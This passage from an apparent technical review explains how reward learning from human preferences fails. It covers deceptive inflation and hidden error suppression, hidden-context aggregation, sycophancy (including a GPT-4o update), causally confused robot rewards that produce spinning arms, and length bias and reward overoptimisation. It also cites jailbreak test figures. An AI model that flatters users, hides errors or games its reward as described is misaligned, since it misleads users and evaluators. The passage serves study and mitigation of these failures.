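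Lang and colleagues prove a general version for cases where each state always looks the same to the evaluator. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF selects the policy that looks best. If the truly best policy doesn't look best, the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The same applies to DPO. More labels from the same evaluators therefore only give a more precise estimate of how good policies look to them.

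Giving the learning program information about what the evaluator could see helps in some cases. Lang and colleagues tested this in four small simulations, in which the program was given the evaluator's exact beliefs. It found the best policy in three of them, while the ordinary method found it in none. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the comparisons still left several rewards possible. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. The evaluator's choices therefore reveal only an average value for the two cases, and a reward function that assigns an enormous value to success with hidden errors can fit every choice.

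Better evidence has to come from different labels. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing cheap judgments of logs with expensive judgments of complete records, or letting evaluators question the system about what it did. Their own examples are tiny and use simulated evaluators whose beliefs are known. For evidence from real language models, they cite other work, including Wen and colleagues' 2024 paper *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

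### One reward for people who disagree

Most preference datasets combine choices from many people, and the reward model is trained without information about who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for information that affects people's choices but isn't given to the reward model. They prove that, when there is hidden context, the usual fitting method ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average probability that people prefer it to the other options.

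Suppose a chatbot can explain a theorem with a brief statement, an example or a full proof. Sixty per cent of people prefer them in that order. The other 40% rank the example first, the proof second and the brief statement last. Everyone always chooses according to their own ranking, and each pair of options comes up equally often.

- The brief statement beats each alternative 60% of the time, so its average is 60%.
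- The example beats the brief statement 40% of the time and the proof every time, for an average of 70%.
- The proof beats the brief statement 40% of the time and never beats the example, for an average of 20%.

The learned reward ranks the example first, the brief statement second and the proof last, but neither group ranks them in this order. With the brief statement's reward set to 0, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives the example a reward of about 0.31 and the proof about −1.24. This fit predicts that people will choose the example over the brief statement 58% of the time, although 60% of people prefer the brief statement.

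The voting rule also gives people a reason to lie. If the majority claims to like the example least, the example's average falls to 40% and the proof's rises to 50%. The brief statement then wins with 60%.

One could defend the example as a fair compromise, since everyone ranks it first or second. But comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe an assistant that gives college admissions advice, mostly to users from high-income families. Mentioning the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, mildly annoys most users but is extremely useful to the rest.

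They suggest an 80/20 split but don't put numbers on the benefits. Suppose mentioning the grant has a benefit of −1 for a high-income user and 20 for a low-income one. The average benefit is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, so the assistant should mention it. But 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out, so the fitted reward for leaving it out is higher by log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. If the benefit to low-income users were only 2, the average would be −0.4 and the assistant should leave it out. The comparisons would be the same in both cases, so a designer couldn't use them to tell which case was real, however many were collected.

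Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average benefits from such data, even with unlimited comparisons. They also show that if disagreement acts like random noise with the same distribution for every option, the learned reward usually still ranks options by their average value. They warn that average benefit isn't always the right goal, because it can give a small group with extreme preferences too much influence.

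The same thing happens when people follow different instructions. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, half of the labels record which answer is more helpful and honest, and half record which is less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together. They then tested them on *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, and on ordinary requests:

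| Training labels | Scores the harmful answer to a jailbreak higher | Agrees with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model is much safer than the helpfulness model, but it still favours the harmful answer for one in four jailbreak prompts. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute this to the pooling, which can let an answer's harm be outweighed if the answer is very helpful.

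Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of possible scores for each answer. On the combined data, one version favoured harmful answers to 32.1% of the jailbreaks when they used its average score, but only 13.4% when they used the pessimistic end of the range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2% either way. An unusually wide range can also be a sign of hidden context. Recording which instruction each person followed would solve the problem more directly, but that wouldn't work if people read the same instruction in different ways.

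### Approval that differs from benefit

People can see a complete answer, agree about it and still approve of something that doesn't help them. The best-known example is *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to flatter users or agree with their mistakes. An early study by Sharma and colleagues traced it partly to human labels. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), the study found that matching a user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred in the HH-RLHF dataset. People and reward models also sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

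Agreement is not always a fault, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore measured agreement separately for valid and invalid claims. They took up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and had a language model rate how far each answer supported the user's claim. The rater matched human judgments on about 92% of test items. The figures below give the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

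| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in every dataset, so people don't simply reward flattery. The strongest preference for flattery was in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions. Users there who were wrong about a moral or personal matter clearly favoured answers that supported them. In Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries to study different values, annotators slightly preferred correction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people judge differently when choosing for themselves than when a study asks them to think about values.

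If most users in a dataset are right, they have good reason to approve of responses that agree with them, but a reward model may learn from their approval that agreement is good in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking how often a dataset contains claims that need correction and giving those cases more weight. That would help more than collecting more votes of the same kind.

A slight bias in the reward can change the policy a lot. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive this from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β. Suppose the starting model endorses a user's false belief 30% of the time, and endorsing answers score 0.5 more than corrections. The best policy endorses the belief 54% of the time at β = 0.5 and 98% at β = 0.1. If corrections score 0.5 more instead, the rate at β = 0.5 falls to 14%.

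In general, Shapira and colleagues show that sycophancy rises when endorsing a false belief correlates with a high value of exp(r̂/β) among the starting model's answers. Optimisation can amplify this correlation but can't create it, so it must come from the learned reward and, ultimately, from the people who supplied the labels. Optimisation also has little to amplify if the starting model almost never endorses the false belief. In their experiments, the reward often favoured agreement, and behaviour shifted in every set-up.

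Preference training may nevertheless contribute less to sycophancy than this account suggests. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters after each stage of training. They used three benchmarks, which measure whether a model gives in when its correct answers are challenged, whether it adopts the user's opinions, and how much it flatters users when giving personal advice. Scores on the advice benchmark were between 41% and 53% before any training on instructions, and between 75% and 84% after the models had learned to imitate example answers. Preference training, which came next, raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

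So a chatbot's sycophancy doesn't prove that people's preferences taught it to flatter, since it may have learned this from the examples it imitated. The preference data may still be partly at fault, because by the arithmetic above, a reward that clearly favoured correction should have reduced the existing sycophancy unless the training was too weak. The preference stage in these models used DPO or a similar method, so the study provides little evidence about separately trained reward models.

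Reward signals from AI judges can have the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with rubrics that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness, and compared the results with training on rubrics that downplayed those values. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the rubrics that emphasised them. The researchers had picked these values because they were likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values moved the results in both directions.

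Without any training, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect, raising inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models. Someone who sees flattery in a finished product should therefore check the prompt before blaming the reward.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The most public case of sycophancy involved GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

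OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to the reward. The update had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the company said the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

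For example, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 2 and a flattering one 1, while the thumbs signal scores them 0 and 3. With a 20% weight on the thumbs signal, the honest answer wins by 1.6 to 1.4. At 30%, it loses by 1.4 to 1.6. Only the weight has changed, and the optimiser has correctly favoured the higher-scoring answer both times.

The checks before release failed for a similar reason. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI's offline tests missed the problem, and the testers' instructions covered tone and style but not specifically sycophancy. Some testers still felt the model was slightly off. OpenAI went ahead with the release because users rated the new version well in A/B tests, in which different users get different versions.

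Those ratings, like the thumbs, recorded how users felt about an answer soon after reading it. A larger A/B test would have measured the same reaction more precisely. To find out whether the answers were good for people, OpenAI would have had to measure, for example, whether the model corrected false claims or how users fared later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change its training methods and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, and to add more ways for users to give feedback.

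OpenAI's own account describes several changes made at once, so it doesn't establish how much of the flattery came from the thumbs signal alone. Measuring this would require comparing two training runs that differ only in that signal.

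## Features that predict choices but are not what people want

A reward model can also go wrong when every label is correct. If two features always occur together in the comparisons, people's choices can't show which one mattered. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough to store toys. In every comparison, the large box is red, the small one is blue, and the person chooses the large one. A reward model can predict all of these choices from colour alone.

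The Bradley–Terry formula shows why a learned reward that fits people's choices can still miss what they want. Suppose the reward adds *a* points for the larger box and *b* points for a red one. The large red box then scores *a* + *b* points more than the other box, and any two values that add up to 3 give the person's choice a probability of 95%. With *a* = 3 and *b* = 0, the reward depends only on size, and with *a* = 0 and *b* = 3, it depends only on colour. Both rewards have the same loss, and both predict new choices equally well as long as the large box stays red. If a large blue box appears next to a small red one, the difference becomes *a* − *b*. The size reward still gives the large box a probability of 95%, but the colour reward gives it 5%.

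Researchers call it *causal confusion* when a reward model relies on something that accompanies the cause of a preference instead of the cause itself. Tien and colleagues call the result *reward misidentification*, where a learned reward predicts unseen choices well but produces bad behaviour once a policy is trained on it.

### High accuracy, bad behaviour

The most detailed evidence comes from Tien and colleagues' three robot tasks: Feeding, Itch Scratching and Reacher. In Reacher, an arm with two joints has to move its tip to a target.

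To make the training data, Tien and colleagues trained an expert policy on the true reward and recorded runs in which it acted at random anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time. A simulated labeller then used the true reward to compare every run with every other. The largest dataset had 324 runs, which make 324 × 323 / 2 = 52,326 pairs. Another 60 runs supplied 1,770 pairs for testing. The researchers fitted a small neural network to the choices and trained a policy on its output for one million steps. For comparison, they trained a policy on the true reward for the same number of steps. The figures are averages over three random seeds:

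| Task | Test accuracy of the learned reward | Success, policy trained on learned reward | Success, policy trained on true reward | Learned return of the two policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 and 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 and 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 and 10.3 |

The last column rules out a failure of the optimiser as the main cause. If training had failed to find good behaviour, the bad policy would have scored below the good one on the learned reward. It scored higher in all three tasks, while its true return was much lower. In Itch Scratching, the bad policy's true return was −47 and the good policy's was 248.

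A fourth robot, HalfCheetah, has to run forwards, and its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is one of the reward model's inputs. With the largest dataset, the policy trained on the learned reward did badly, but the learned reward also scored it far below the good policy, at 191 against 816. Tien and colleagues therefore attribute the failure to the reinforcement learning rather than the learned reward, and expect that longer or better-tuned training would fix it. With only 780 comparisons, however, the learned reward scored the worse policy higher, at 1,608 against 1,101.

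More data helped unevenly in the other tasks. As the number of comparisons rose from 780 to 7,140 and then 52,326, success in Feeding rose from 5.7% to 43.7% and then 60.3%. Reacher only rose from 4.0% to 10.0%, and Itch Scratching never exceeded 1.3%. The largest dataset is less varied than its size suggests, because all its pairs come from the same 324 runs. Every run mixes the same expert with random movements, so judging more pairs can't add behaviour that neither produces. Recording a policy at different stages of its training, another common way to get varied runs, worked no better in Reacher.

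### What the rewards measured instead

The Reacher robot learned to fold its arm and spin, even though the learned reward correctly scored a folded arm below one that reached the target. To find out why, Tien and colleagues drew *saliency maps*, which show how much the reward would change at each step if one input rose slightly. They found that the reward rose slightly with the speed at which the joints turned. High speed and high true reward were weakly correlated in the training data, so the model had picked up a link that was irrelevant to the task.

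A feature with a small weight in the learned reward can still dominate it if the policy can make the feature very large. Suppose the learned reward is minus the distance to the target plus 0.1 times the speed. If distances in the training data run from 0 to 10 and speeds stay below 5, the speed term adds less than 0.5 and rarely changes which of two runs scores higher. But an arm that stays 10 away from the target and spins at a speed of 200 scores −10 + 20 = 10, while an arm resting on the target scores 0. The real maps also showed that the reward penalised effort at one joint and rewarded it at the other, when it should have penalised both, and that it wrongly rose with distance from the target in one direction.

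In Feeding, the reward used a relevant feature in the wrong way. The true reward falls with the distance between spoon and mouth, whichever side the spoon is on. The model's input was a signed difference, which is negative in front of the mouth and positive behind it. Almost all the recorded runs approached from the front, where a larger signed difference always means a smaller distance:

| Position of the spoon | Minus the distance (correct) | Signed difference (learned) |
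|---|---|---|
| 10 cm in front of the mouth | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 10 cm behind the mouth | −10 | +10 |

The two columns rank any pair of positions in front of the mouth the same way, so comparisons between those positions can't be used to tell the columns apart. A policy trained on the signed difference is rewarded for moving the spoon past the mouth, and the robot moved it behind the patient's head. The saliency map shows that the signed difference had a positive effect on the learned reward throughout, whereas in a correct reward the effect would become negative as the spoon passed the head.

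The Itch Scratching robot had the same problem with signed differences. Its reward also put too much weight on the movement of two joints, and the robot turned the end of its arm in circles while keeping the tool near the itch.

### Changing one thing at a time

Tien and colleagues then varied the inputs, the labels and the size of the model. They began with *distractors*, inputs that the true reward doesn't use. In Reacher, these include the joints' angles and speeds. Performance got worse almost in proportion to the number of distractors, and removing all of them improved it greatly. In Feeding, removing distractors didn't help, because the true reward also needs the signed difference, which is therefore not a distractor.

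Hiding a relevant input did more damage. When the reward model for Feeding had no information about what happened to the food, the policy trained on it succeeded 4.0% of the time. It brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time with the same inputs hidden, so only the reward model needed this information. With all relevant inputs included, the learned reward led to 97.3% success in this experiment, compared with 60.3% in the main results, so the figures for Feeding depend a good deal on the set-up.

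Random labelling errors did harm here, although they usually average out in a large dataset. Tien and colleagues tried labellers who chose between runs at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, gave less weight to the early part of a run, skipped pairs in which both runs were bad, or made a mistake 10% of the time. The learned rewards' test accuracy stayed high, but the policies got much worse. The Bradley–Terry labeller mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs, yet adding more of its labels seemed to make the policies worse. Some rewards with a validation accuracy of 99.5% produced worse policies than rewards with 98.5% fitted to less data. Measured by EPIC distance, a reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than one learned from clean labels on the training data, but further from it on the states that the policy later visited.

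Larger reward models didn't reliably help either. In Feeding with the largest dataset, performance rose steadily with model size. In Reacher it rose at first, then fell below that of the smallest model. With small datasets, larger models did worse.

Reward learning failed on the Itch Scratching task even with more data, a larger model, perfect labels, no distractors and every relevant input. To count as a scratch, the tool has to touch the right spot, move a minimum distance from its last point of contact and not press too hard. The reward model received the positions and forces needed to detect a scratch, but its saliency map was nearly constant over time, as if each input always mattered in the same way. Performance improved sharply when the researchers added an input that recorded whether a scratch had happened. They suspect that the model learns simple patterns that hold throughout a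 run instead of a rule that combines several inputs and applies only in certain situations.

### Better comparisons for robots

Tien and colleagues tried to fix this problem by keeping the policy close to the behaviour in the training data. They trained a classifier to tell that behaviour from the policy's, used it to estimate the KL divergence between the two, and subtracted a multiple of this estimate from the reward. None of the four penalty strengths they tried helped, and the policies got worse. The classifier was a learned function fixed before training, so the policy apparently found ways to exploit it too.

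Tien and colleagues also collected new comparisons during training, as Christiano and colleagues had. In each of 50 rounds, the labeller compared ten fresh runs with one another and with the old ones, and the program updated the reward and the policy. The policy still performed poorly, although test error was very low. Adding the policy's latest behaviour to a dataset of 52,326 old pairs may change the reward too slowly. Tien and colleagues call this experiment preliminary, and Christiano and colleagues had found that fresh comparisons helped in Pong, so it doesn't show that new data is useless.

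Another approach is to choose the comparisons more carefully. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid tasks, each with a misleading feature. In three of them, an agent walks to a goal while carrying a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. In most recordings the agent goes straight to the goal and stops there, so still water correlates with success. But an agent rewarded for still water could stop anywhere. The researchers limited runs with low returns to 10% of the data, because real datasets contain few failures when failures are expensive. This makes the confusion harder to detect, because the runs that would expose it, in which the agent stops in the wrong place, are failures.

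The IMPEC method picks the run whose rank would be most informative for the reward model, then collects comparisons until it can place that run in a single ordered list. If A beats B and B beats C, it adds "A beats C" without another query. In a task where the agent has to cross a row of lava through a gap, IMPEC reached an average return of 17.7 with 300 queries, compared with 8.7 for ordinary preference learning. The ordinary method still sometimes failed with 900 comparisons, and needed 1,500 to become as consistent as IMPEC.

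These results are encouraging but weak. Each average comes from five runs, and the advantage was clearly larger than chance would explain in only one of the six tasks. In a separate test with 25 runs per method, 2 runs failed with IMPEC and 6 with the ordinary method, a difference for which Chen and colleagues report a p-value of 0.08. Choosing informative pairs without building the ordered list also led to 6 failures, so active selection alone didn't help. IMPEC may also be fragile with human labellers, because one wrong answer can put a run in the wrong place in the list, and the program will then derive more wrong preferences from it.

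Hwang and colleagues ask people to choose between two runs and give a reason. A language model turns a reason such as "the cube is larger" into a direction in the space where the reward model represents runs. They split each run's representation into a part along that direction and a remainder, then train the reward model so that the first part explains the choice and the remainder scores about the same for both runs.

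They tested this with a simulated arm that had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube always had the same colour within each task, and for the test they swapped the colours. The figures show how often the reward model scored the correct run higher when the task was to pick up the larger cube:

| Input to the reward model | Labels | Same colours | Colours swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
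| Simulator's state | Choices only | 95.3% | 60.0% |
| Simulator's state | Choices and reasons | 99.3% | 82.0% |
| Images | Choices only | 87.0% | 16.7% |
| Images | Choices and reasons | 98.0% | 70.7% |

Each model learned two tasks, one in which the larger cube was red and one in which it was blue. Given images but no reasons, the model chose the wrong cube in five out of six swapped images, so it had mostly learned colour. Adding two more tasks raised accuracy on swapped images from 16.7% to 53.3% without reasons. With reasons, accuracy reached 96.0%. For models without reasons, more varied data therefore helped, but more comparisons of the same kind did little.

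People wouldn't have to explain every choice. When only a quarter of the pairs came with a reason, accuracy in the swapped test was still 78.3% with the simulator's state as input. But a program wrote the reasons, and in the cube tasks they always named the right feature. People's explanations may be vague or wrong. Hwang and colleagues have not tested the method on real robots. In one of the four tasks, the models trained with reasons did slightly worse than a model trained on the same tasks without them.

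### Length, layout and tone in language models

The comparisons used to train language models have similar gaps. A thorough answer is often longer than a careless one, so length predicts people's choices even if nobody wants extra words. A reward model that has learned to favour length will give a higher score to an answer padded with repetition. Singhal and colleagues documented this link in 2023, and it remains the best-studied example. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists other cues that a program can count, including paragraph breaks, bold type and exclamation marks.

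A correlation between length and score doesn't prove a fault, because longer answers may be better. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore compared pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote an answer to make it longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. It then rewrote the result to remove the feature, so that both answers in a pair were the model's rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the scores of four open reward models.

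On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness they did so more than half the time, which is worse than chance. They favoured the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs and the answer with a list in 89.5%, but they disagreed with people about lists only around 15% of the time, because people also liked lists. So how often a reward model favours a feature doesn't show whether it is making a mistake unless people have judged the same pairs. Three commercial language models used as judges had similar problems, especially with length and vagueness.

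To find the source, Bharadwaj and colleagues looked at 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train all four reward models. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time. This slight preference may have come from other qualities of those answers. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. The models had apparently turned weak patterns in the data into a strong rule, but the study shows only a correlation, and the researchers didn't train new models on data without those patterns.

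Developers have known for some years that reward models can favour long answers, and some of the newest models now err towards short ones. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 words and a padded correct one of about 477 words. A reward model that measures only correctness should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. An older model scored the correct answer higher much more often when it was padded, and did no better than chance when it wasn't. Several newer models, trained on data selected to remove the preference for length, scored the correct answer higher less often when it was padded, and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

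*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports the same reversal in mathematical reasoning, where the ordinary reward models it tested gave longer answers lower scores. Answers that leave out necessary steps can therefore be a symptom of length bias, just as long-winded ones can.

Fein and colleagues found other cues that persist in current models. All five reward models scored a plain wrong answer above the same wrong answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer began with that phrase and the wrong one didn't, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Scores also depended on where the correct option was in a list, and slightly on how closely an answer resembled the style of particular language models. The correlations with style averaged only about 0.1, but were between 0.2 and 0.4 for some models. A policy that writes in a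 favoured style would get a higher reward without writing better answers.

### Removing one feature at a time

Early remedies treated length as a separate part of the reward. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes ODIN, a method from 2024 that fits one score for quality and another for length, then discards the length score before training the policy. Somebody must identify the misleading feature before such methods can be used. Averaging several reward models, as Christiano and colleagues did, doesn't require this, but it doesn't remove errors that all the models share, and models fitted to the same comparisons are likely to share the errors that those comparisons don't rule out.

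Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs of answers in which neither had a given misleading feature, such as heavy jargon, rewrote the rejected answer to include it, and kept the original choice. Further training on these pairs cut the reward models' disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, with little effect on a general accuracy test. Most of the gain came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by 22.8 and 17.1 percentage points. For length it fell by only 3.4 points, and for lists it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. The reward models had favoured lists about as much as people did, and the new data made them favour lists too little. The study tested only single questions in English.

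Fein and colleagues change a trained reward model without retraining it. Just before its final layer, the model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. They subtract the average point for concise answers from the average point for padded ones to get a direction that represents length. They then remove each answer's component along that direction, and the final layer scores what remains. In two dimensions, if length lies along the horizontal axis, an answer at (3, 2) moves to (0, 2).

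In the older reward model, this correction reduced the correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on a general test fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to each mathematics problem, 62.8% of the picks were correct with the correction, compared with 62.1% without it. The correction therefore removes much of the bias with little loss of accuracy, but it barely improves the answers. It also works only for features that lie roughly along one direction. When Fein and colleagues tried it on sycophancy, it couldn't reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or doing some other damage.

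Correcting a reward for one unwanted feature can also make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on a current reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token. With the strongest penalty, answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. However, the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Scores on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor factual accuracy, so the penalty caused the decline.

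Lamparth and colleagues explain that admitting doubt takes words and that reward models already score confident wording higher, so a policy penalised for length drops its caveats first. Shorter answers may also leave less room to work out a fact, which would lower accuracy even without a shift towards confidence. The experiment used one policy and one reward model, with four seeds for each penalty. Judged by length alone, the penalty would have looked successful. The drop in accuracy, seen alone, might have been blamed on the optimiser, although it was correctly optimising the modified reward.

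The same researchers retested a published correction that estimates how the reward varies with length across all prompts and subtracts the trend. On a set of general prompts, it lowered the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across five reward models. But a policy has to choose between answers to the same prompt, and in that comparison the four newest models penalised length after the correction, three of them with a larger bias than before. On mathematics problems, all five favoured length after the correction. The overall correlation can be near zero even when a model favours length on some prompts and penalises it on others.

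Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on such corrections. In five of them, the true reward fell in at least one setting, although for two of the five the fall appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues reran the tests. Another twelve showed that the trained policy had improved but didn't check whether it had started to exploit other features. The rest didn't measure the effect on true reward. None of the 30 measured how confident the policy had become, even though a length penalty is especially likely to change confidence. The reviewers recommend testing each correction with at least two different starting models and reporting any change in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside the change in correctness.

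## Why optimisation finds the errors in a learned reward

A reward model that is accurate on average can still produce a very bad policy, because optimisation favours the answers that the model overrates. The model may overrate an answer because of a misleading feature, such as length or colour. The damage depends on how much more often the trained policy gives overrated answers than they appear in the data.

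### From average error to a policy's error

Consider a single prompt. Let μ(y) be the probability of answer y in the data on which engineers fit or test the reward. Let r(y) be its true reward and r̂(y) its learned reward, with the zero point of r̂ set to match. The mean absolute error on the data is

ε = Σ μ(y) · |r̂(y) − r(y)|

A policy π gives the answers different probabilities, so its learned return is off by a different average:

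Ĵ(π) − J(π) = Σ π(y) · [r̂(y) − r(y)]

Ignoring the signs of the errors can only make this sum larger. Multiplying and dividing each term by μ(y) then gives

Ĵ(π) − J(π) ≤ Σ [π(y)/μ(y)] · μ(y) · |r̂(y) − r(y)|

Let C be the largest of the ratios π(y)/μ(y). Putting C in place of every ratio again can only make the sum larger, and the rest of the sum is ε. So

Ĵ(π) − J(π) ≤ C · ε

C measures coverage. It equals 1 if the policy's answers are distributed exactly as in the data. It is infinite if the policy ever gives an answer that has no chance of appearing in the data, and a small error on the data then guarantees nothing about the error on the policy's answers.

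C can grow very fast as answers get longer. If training makes each token of a 200-token answer only 5% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 17,000 times as likely (1.05²⁰⁰). The KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio over the policy's answers, so it can stay small while C is large.

By the earlier limit on regret, the learned reward overvalues the trained policy's behaviour by at most C · ε. The same argument limits how much it undervalues the best policy's behaviour, using that policy's own ratio. The task and the data determine the best policy's ratio, but the trained policy's ratio also depends on the optimiser, which moves the policy towards behaviour with high r̂.

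### One bad answer in a thousand

Suppose a starting model gives one bad answer with probability 0.001. The answer's true reward is 0, but its learned reward is 10. All other answers have a true reward of about 1, and the reward model scores them correctly. On answers sampled from the starting model, the reward model's mean error is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01.

This reward model looks excellent in an ordinary test. The bad answer turns up in about 0.2% of random pairs, so the model ranks about 99.8% of pairs correctly. A test on 1,000 pairs has a 14% chance of not including the bad answer.

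Under a KL penalty with β = 1, the earlier formula for the best policy gives the bad answer a weight of 0.001 × exp(10) = 22.0 and the others together 0.999 × exp(1) = 2.7, so the bad answer takes 22.0 / 24.7 = 89% of the probability. At β = 2, it takes about 8%. The table also includes *best-of-n sampling*, a simpler form of optimisation that draws n answers from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest learned reward:

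| Policy | Probability of the bad answer | Ratio to the data | Learned return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.1% | 1 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| KL penalty, β = 2 | 8.3% | 83 | 1.74 | 0.92 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 89% | 890 | 9.01 | 0.11 |
| Best of 10 | 1.0% | 10 | 1.09 | 0.99 |
| Best of 1,000 | 63% | 632 | 6.69 | 0.37 |

At β = 1, the bound is 890 × 0.01 = 8.9, and the actual gap between learned and true return is also 8.9. The bound is exact here because the only error is on the answer whose probability grew the most. To guarantee a gap below 0.1 for this policy, the mean error would have to be below about 0.0001.

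Best-of-n sampling can only return an answer it has drawn, so it never makes an answer more than n times as likely. C is therefore at most n, and with n = 10 the gap can't exceed 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. This protection comes from weak optimisation and disappears as n grows. The chance that the bad answer is among the n samples is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 1% for 10 samples and 63% for 1,000.

None of these policies results from a failure of the optimiser. The policy at β = 1 is exactly optimal for its objective, and its learned return is nine times that of the starting model.

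### How the true reward rises and then falls

In the example, training can only do harm, because the ordinary answers are all about equally good. In practice, a learned reward usually picks out better answers at first. Gao and colleagues were the first to measure systematically how long this lasts, using their gold model in place of people.

They optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against the smaller "proxy" reward models, either by best-of-n sampling or by PPO without a KL penalty. They then compared the gold score with d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, after shifting the scores so that the starting model averaged 0. Two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

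- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

The number *a* describes the early gain, and *b* describes how quickly the errors offset it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to the starting model's level at d = a/b. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, for instance, the peak is at d = 2. This is a divergence of 4, which takes about 150 samples to reach. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and declines more slowly. Its formula can't hold at the start of training, where it implies an infinite slope.

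Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its predictions with up to 60,000 samples. They found no good formula for the proxy score, which kept growing roughly in line with d while the gold score fell.

Larger reward models delayed the decline. In reinforcement learning, *b* shrank as the reward model grew, while *a* stayed nearly the same. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons gave a much better gold score, but making four passes over the same comparisons gave the same score as one pass.

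A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its highest gold score at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was similar, so the larger policy did not exploit the reward model noticeably sooner. It gained less from optimisation because it started out better. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, and they warn that a much more capable policy might manipulate its reward model, in which case the pattern might not hold.

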